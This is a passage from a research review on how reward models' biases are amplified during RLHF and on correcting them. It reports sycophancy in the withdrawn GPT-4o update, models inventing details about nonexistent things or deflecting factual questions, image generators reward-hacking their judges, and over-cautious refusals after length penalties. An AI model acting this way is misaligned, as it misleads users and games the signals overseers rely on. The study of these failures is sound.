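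These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. To test whether the gap predicted behaviour, the researchers had a different model answer the same prompts without either instruction, and used a reward model to pick the best of *N* answers. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap.

The experiment used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the winners, so the two results were likely to match to some extent. But it also showed that a gap measured on answers written to instruction carried over to another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may also have produced different styles, so part of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement itself.

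They also found that a version of the second model retrained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence, because that version's developers apparently used a different reward model, whose gaps are unknown.

### Forecasts made before training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance rule more strictly by fixing their predictions in advance. They made eight versions of a reward model that scored headings and bold type, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower than a control version did. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and calculated how each attribute varied with the change in score among answers to the same prompt. They then trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters against each version for 200 steps, starting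 from six different checkpoints.

The rule got the direction right for all 20 changes that it predicted consistently across the six starting points. With one scaling factor fitted for each attribute, it explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length. These figures leave out two of the eight reward models, under which many answers grew until they hit the length limit. The team had decided beforehand to exclude such cases.

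The researchers also made predictions from a form of matched pairs, deleting an attribute from an answer and recording how much the score fell. These predictions explained 50% of the change. They did about as well as the covariance rule on formatting, but explained only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance rule. The comparison is a little unfair to matched pairs because the team had no edit for length. But an auditor also has no edit for an attribute that nobody has thought to test, and such an attribute can grow because it accompanies one that the judge rewards.

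The rule was less reliable at predicting how much the attributes would change. After 200 steps, they had changed only about a quarter as much as the weak-pressure formula implies for a fully optimised policy. An auditor can therefore rely more on the predicted direction than on percentages like those in the worked example.

Forecasts of overall harm also became less accurate as training continued. Wang, Zhang and colleagues predicted how far each edited reward model would push the original reward model's scores above those of two stronger reward models, which they used as the standard of quality. The predicted and actual rankings of the edits correlated at 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but at −0.77 by the end of training. When they instead replaced the reward model with better-trained ones, the early ranking held.

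The theory explains why forecasts can expire. Shapira and colleagues show that, as β increases, an attribute changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score among the outputs of the *current* policy:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$$

The covariance changes as training changes the outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recalculated it after 400 steps against a reward model that rewarded formatting less. The pressure on formatting had doubled in a run with β = 50 and changed sign in one with β = 200. They recommend repeating the measurement on a checkpoint during training.

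### Faults that a judge rewards and faults it overlooks

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both had learned from the same pool of preference data and were about equally accurate. The researchers trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model against each reward model. They then asked the resulting models 300 factual questions and also asked them about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws, novels and towns.

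| Model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before optimisation | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen judge | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama judge | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before optimisation | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama judge | 30% | 98% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen judge | 100% | 10% |

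The Qwen judge scored invented details above honest uncertainty from the start, and models trained against it invented details more and more often, until almost all their answers contained them. Models trained against the Llama judge learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

Optimisation hardly changed sycophancy in any of the models, because the judges neither rewarded nor penalised it. Both judges gave similar scores to answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion and answers that did not, although the two stronger reward models used as the standard scored the sycophantic answers clearly lower.

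An auditor relying on the starting gap would have missed one of the changes in the table. The Llama judge initially scored the Qwen model's inventions and its honest uncertainty equally, yet invention fell from 83% to 17% after training. The training requests were ordinary ones that rarely concerned things that don't exist, so the model probably learned to deflect on those requests and carried the habit over to questions about things that don't exist. Auditors should therefore measure gaps on the prompts that developers will use for training, as well as on those designed to expose a fault.

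Wang, Du and colleagues also examined three series of public models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in the final stage, which rewards verifiable correctness without a reward model. This timing is consistent with preference training amplifying formatting, although other things also changed between stages.

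### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

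The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The covariance rule shows how this could happen. When a developer adds rewards, the combined gap is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing answers 0.5 points lower on average than other answers, and user ratings score them 0.6 points higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined gap is −0.39 and sycophancy falls. With equal weights, the same two rewards give a gap of +0.05 and sycophancy starts to rise.

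OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

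OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither score gaps nor rates of sycophancy, so the case is consistent with the rule but does not test it.

### Training image generators against judges

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro against several judges. These included HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt. The researchers also combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

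Training mostly raised the score that the generator was optimising, but often lowered others. Optimising for HPSv2 produced striking, oversaturated colours and pictures that matched their prompts less well on automatic measures. Optimising for the detector and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower beauty scores. The descriptions of colour and composition come from looking at the pictures, but they match what each judge favours. Similarly, optimisation made faces more attractive in the tests by Mannering and colleagues.

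Whichever judge they optimised against, Hong and colleagues also found structural artefacts, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They then had the judges score 202 pairs, each with one clean picture and one with artefacts. HPSv2 preferred the clean picture in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. ORM gave the two pictures the same score in 149 pairs, and the detector did so in 143. ImageReward did best of the existing judges, preferring the clean picture in 133.

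The researchers describe the artefacts as a universal form of reward hacking, in which the generator exploits the judge's weaknesses to raise its score. Their benchmark results are weaker evidence that training made artefacts more common. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of pictures generated from a separate set of prompts.

| Trained against | Realism, 1B model | Beauty, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Beauty, 7B model |
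|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Realism rose in six of the eight trained models. Training only slightly changed scores on another benchmark, which measures how plausible a picture's contents are. The artefacts may therefore have been present before training, and training against the judges may have done little to remove them, as happened with sycophancy in the study of the Qwen and Llama judges. The larger model trained against HPSv2 shows the clearest sign of harm, as its pictures became more beautiful and less realistic.

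Newer generators and much more preference data do not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, training the generator FLUX.2-dev against a preference judge alone kept raising its score, while the quality of its pictures levelled off and then declined. Another generator, Ideogram-4, fared worse when trained against the judge built from about 5 million votes, together with a reward for rendering requested text correctly. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, its best version won just 27% of the time against the model before this training.

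Even with added rewards for following the prompt, FLUX.2-dev kept adding garbled text that nobody had requested and drifting towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports a similar drift towards bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. Its example is a picture optimised against HPSv3 that scores highly but omits details from the prompt. The focus on people was observed in optimised pictures, so it could come from a preference for people or for some other attribute that accompanies them.

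## Correcting a judge and checking that the bias has not moved

A developer who expects training to amplify a judge's bias can correct the judge first. Existing corrections change the judge's training data, internal activations or final scores, and most have reduced the bias they targeted in at least some tests. But a correction can also strengthen another bias or remove something useful, and tests on a fixed set of answers can miss both problems.

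### Retraining on matched pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on matched pairs, labelling the version with more of the unwanted attribute as the worse one. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the human votes.

He and colleagues build training pairs by taking ordinary preference pairs and writing one of the biases they have discovered into the losing answer, leaving the winning answer unchanged. They then drop any pair in which the winner is no longer clearly better. They report that retraining the judge on the remaining pairs reduced reward hacking and largely preserved its general ability.

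Both methods put the unwanted attribute in the losing answer, so a judge can fit the new labels by penalising the attribute instead of ignoring it. The newer reward models that mark down padded solutions may have learned to do so in a similar way. Adding the attribute to some winning answers would make it a less reliable sign of a bad answer.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before its last layer, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how it represents length, the researchers average the activations for padded correct solutions and subtract the average for concise ones. Scaled to size 1, the result is a direction *p*. They then remove the part of an answer's activations *h* that lies along this direction:

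$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes all of *h*'s component along *p*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4), and the last layer can no longer use the first number.

On maths problems, the correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions for DeBERTa, which had favoured padding, and for the newer models, which had penalised it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, and average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction did no significant damage, but their test was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points, about the spread among the top five reward models.

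The method also worked for hedging. After the correction, every judge preferred plain answers on questions it could answer and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. But the right strength of correction varied between judges. With labels of low, medium and high confidence, fully removing the bias direction raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, evidently because the direction also carried useful information.

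Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce sycophancy, a judge's agreement with mistaken users, without also reducing its agreement with correct users or causing other harm. They conclude that the judges represent agreement along the same directions as signals needed for judging.

### Penalties and averages

Shapira and colleagues leave the judge alone and subtract a penalty λ from its score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing. By the rule in the previous section, sycophancy grows when agreeing answers have a larger average *e*^(β*r*) (*m*₁) than the rest (*m*₀). The penalty multiplies *m*₁ by *e*^(−βλ), so growth stops when

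$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example with a few high-scoring sycophantic answers, sycophancy falls at β = 1 without a penalty, but β = 2 requires a penalty of 0.71 points.

This policy is the closest to what uncorrected training would produce among all those that do not increase sycophancy. It does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the base policy. Shapira and colleagues have proved the result but not tested the penalty in training. The penalty also depends on a model that detects agreement, and training may exploit that model's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal.

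Several judges' scores can be averaged without first listing their biases. If two judges have opposite preferences, as HPSv2 and PickScore seem to have for colour, averaging partly cancels them. But if every judge adds half a point for an attractive face, the average includes that half point too. Fein and colleagues note that combining judges cannot single out and remove one bias. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that such combinations reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

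### Choosing corrections for each dataset

With the methods above, a developer must either decide in advance which bias to correct or treat all biases alike. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which of seven attributes to correct for each new dataset: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

BiasReducer edits only the last layer, which multiplies the activations *h* by a list of weights *w*. For each attribute, the researchers find a direction *C* in which the activations vary with that attribute, and reduce the weights along it:

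$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

Removing a direction from the weights has the same effect on the score as removing it from the activations, so the basic operation resembles that of Fein and colleagues. The researchers set the strength λ separately for each attribute, choosing the edit that changes scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred.

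Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. RM-Bench-Hard contains pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other is at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, uses rewritten answers to test for biases such as assertiveness, appeals to authority and sycophancy. The table gives average accuracy. RRM is an existing method that retrains the judge on additional pairs built from its original data.

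| Correction | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retraining on edited pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| Retraining with RRM | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer did best on average, though RRM beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict cannot distinguish a judge that ignores style from one that is biased against long, formatted answers, since a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The correction raised InternLM2-7B's score from 50.7% to 69.6%, but the model may have become better at identifying the answers people preferred or may have acquired the opposite bias. Adding pairs in which people preferred the longer answer would help to show which happened.

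Liu and colleagues also trained two language models against one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results.

| Language model | Trained against | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original judge | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
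| Qwen3-4B | Edited judge | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nothing | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original judge | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited judge | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because it comes from answers that models gave after training. Sycophancy and verbosity both fell, and quality held up. The table does not include confidence or factual accuracy, which both went wrong when another team penalised length.

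### Removed, moved or overcorrected

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a correction that reduces one bias but leads optimisation to exploit another. It classifies a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original judge with one optimised against the corrected judge.

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
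| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human choices may work differently from one fitted to an AI judge's choices.

Correcting a bias can move it from one attribute to another because attributes tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement could have the reverse effect, since making agreeing answers less likely makes all others more likely, including any long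 ones. Both effects are only possibilities, because the association is observational and did not appear when the models gave a bare verdict on who was at fault.

### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

In an invented example, a judge gives an answer 4 points for being long, 2 for sounding confident and 1 for being correct. The audit set has eight answers, one for each combination of long or short, confident or hedged, and correct or wrong. The auditor knows which are correct.

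A developer removes the 4 points for length. On the audit set, length no longer affects the score, and correct answers beat wrong ones in 12 of every 16 pairs, up from 10. The developer then uses the judge to pick the best answers from two generators, each of which produces only two kinds of answer.

| Generator | Answers it produces | Original judge picks | Corrected judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
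| A | Long, hedged and wrong; short, hedged and correct | The wrong answer (4 points to 1) | The correct answer (1 to 0) |
| B | Long, hedged and correct; short, confident and wrong | The correct answer (5 to 2) | The wrong answer (2 to 1) |

The correction succeeds with generator A, but with generator B the chosen answers become more confident and less accurate. The audit results are the same in both cases because the judge and the eight answers are the same. The results are a warning because they show that the judge gives confidence more weight than correctness, but they don't show whether this will do harm with a particular generator.

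*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general version. It starts with a judge that rewards length, a second bias and true quality equally. All three attributes follow normal distributions with the same spread in the base policy. Removing length from the score changes each of the other two by

$$-\beta \times (\text{its correlation with length in the base policy})$$

For example, quality falls if longer answers tend to be better. The paper varies only these correlations to construct four base policies, for which the same correction produces success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Every measurement on the audit set is identical for all four, even if the set includes true quality.

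The names "contaminated success" and "substitution" can mislead because the definition counts any change in the second bias, including a reduction. In the proof's examples of both outcomes, the second bias becomes weaker. An auditor should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

The theorem also allows some uses of existing answers. If the audit set comes from the base policy itself, an auditor who knows β can estimate what training will do by giving high-scoring answers more weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this but warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely produces.

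### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, the same team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four 600-step training runs for each penalty, each with a different random seed.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
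|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Answers changed from right to wrong when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and did not reduce multiple-choice accuracy, but accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points. The model also became slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less well whether it was right. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty is the likely cause.

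The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%, and the smaller fall under the 4-point penalty could be due to chance. "Overconfident" describes only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy.

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies this as harmful substitution, on the grounds that reward models tend to reward confidence and that a length penalty discourages hedging. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model scored the more confident answers higher. A strong penalty might also have damaged the model's answers directly and left it overconfident as a side effect. The team did not measure refusals either, though it cites Miao and colleagues (2025), who found overly cautious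 refusals after training with a similar length penalty.

### Length corrections under best-of-N

The team also tested two published length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. The first, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the activations. The second, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each judge picked the best.

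Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers to all prompts. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A curve fitted across prompts also reflects differences between the prompts, so subtracting it can leave or create a length bias among the answers to one prompt.

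The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers each corrected judge picked with those the original judge picked. A rate below 50% means the correction made the choices worse.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | With curve subtracted | With direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
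| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve reversed the length bias of all three Skywork models and significantly worsened the choices of two judges. Removing a direction did better, as Fein and colleagues also report. It brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the choices of four of the five judges.

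The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose length bias almost disappeared but whose choices became worse, so a smaller bias does not guarantee a better judge. Results on maths problems gave weaker support for the method. Average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounted for the whole gain, and accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. Neither paper measured whether the chosen answers became more confident or sycophantic, so the bias could have moved there even in the four judges that improved.

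This gap in the evidence is common. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the tests just described. Another 12 reported better results after optimisation but did not track enough other biases, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality after optimisation. The survey does not show that these corrections failed, because its standard is strict and a developer can meet it only for a chosen list of biases.

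### A check before deployment

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a correction on the answers that optimisation produces. The developer takes at least two base policies from different model families and optimises each separately against the original judge and the corrected one. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough for a first test. The developer then compares the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers, measuring correctness independently of the judge.

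Best-of-N takes less compute than retraining, and changing the scale of the scores does not affect it. Scale matters in retraining, because a correction that halves all the score differences has the same effect as halving β. Every bias may then seem to shrink only because the scores influence the policy less, so the developer should report the spread of scores before and after the correction. But best-of-N cannot reveal behaviors that the base policy never produces, and even a short training run may miss problems that appear later.

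If quality falls, the developer can try the correction at several lower strengths. If one of them improves quality, the full correction went too far. If none does, the attribute probably carried real information about quality.

The length experiment used four runs for each penalty and 1,000 open-ended questions, which was not enough to establish whether a 4-point fall in accuracy was real. A developer who wants to rule out a loss of that size needs a larger test.

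Image judges need the same check for different attributes, such as colour saturation, brightness, attractiveness and distorted objects, and for how well each picture matches its prompt. Judges with the correction for attractive faces described earlier need it too. The developers tested that correction on finished pictures but not on pictures optimised against the corrected score.
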